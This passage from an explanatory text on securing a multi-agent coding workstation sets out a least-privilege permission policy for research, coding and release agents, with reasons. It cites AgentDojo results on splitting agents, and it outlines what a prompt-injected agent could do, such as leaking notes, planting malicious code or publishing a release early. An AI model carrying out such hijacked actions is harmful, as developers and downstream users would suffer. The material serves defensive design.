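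Splitting an agent in two is worthwhile when the half that reads untrusted text loses a harmful permission, as when Cheng and Tsao separated reading emails from sending them. It helps little when both halves need the same access, for example if both halves of the coding agent can edit the whole repository.

Each split also adds a hand-off through which the agents' permissions can combine. The workstation's notes folder, for example, still lets a web page influence a release. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) proposes looking for such combinations when designing the system. Separating the agents helps only if the hand-offs are narrower than the permissions they replace, for example because a person reviews the code. According to Parkinson and colleagues, starting a fresh session has the same weakness if the new session regains the old one's access.

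In the AgentDojo test, even without Progent, the group of six specialists completed slightly fewer tasks than a single agent and fell for slightly fewer attacks. Shi and colleagues think isolation explains both results, because it hinders cooperation as well as the spread of an attack.

### A complete policy for the workstation

The workstation's matrix covers the web, two folders, the publishing token and the policy file. A complete policy also has to cover shell commands, libraries and requests between agents. In this version, anything not listed is denied:

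| Agent | Permission | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Fetch public web pages, but no private-network addresses | Its work requires the open web, but not the developer's internal services |
| Research | Read and write the notes folder | It has to save its findings and correct earlier ones |
| Coding | Read the notes folder | It uses the findings but has no need to change them |
| Coding | Read and write its own copy of the repository | It has to edit code, and a separate copy lets the developer review changes before merging them |
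| Coding | Run commands in a container without network access | It has to build and test the code, and only the container can restrict what a shell does |
| Coding | Read a folder of approved libraries | Builds need libraries, and read access prevents the agent from planting one for another program to use |
| Coding | Request a release by package name and commit | It has to hand over finished work, and these two fields leave no room for other instructions |
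| Release | Read the main branch and its test results | It has to confirm what it is about to publish |
| Release | Use the publishing tool for one package, with the developer's approval each time | Publishing is its job, but a bad release reaches other people and is hard to undo |

The release agent no longer needs a shell. The publishing tool builds the package in a container without the token, because build scripts come from the repository and could steal it. A separate program then checks the package and the approval before using the token to publish. Releases are infrequent, so the developer will probably read each approval prompt.

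Agents will still have some permissions they don't always use. The coding agent doesn't need a shell to correct a spelling mistake, for example, but removing shell access for such tasks would achieve little, since the container already limits the damage the agent can do.

Whether premise 5 holds depends on the worst each agent could do with its permissions. A hijacked research agent could write false notes or leak the real ones. A hijacked coding agent could put malicious code in its copy of the repository, and a hijacked release agent could ask to publish a reviewed version too early. One developer can probably accept these risks if the notes contain no secrets and the developer actually reviews the code. If the notes included customers' passwords, the research agent's permissions would be too broad, even if it used all of them every day.

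The policy will need to change as the work changes. When the coding agent needs a new library, the developer should add it to the approved folder rather than give the agent's container network access. Granting network access is the quickest fix, but the access would remain long after the agent had downloaded that one library.
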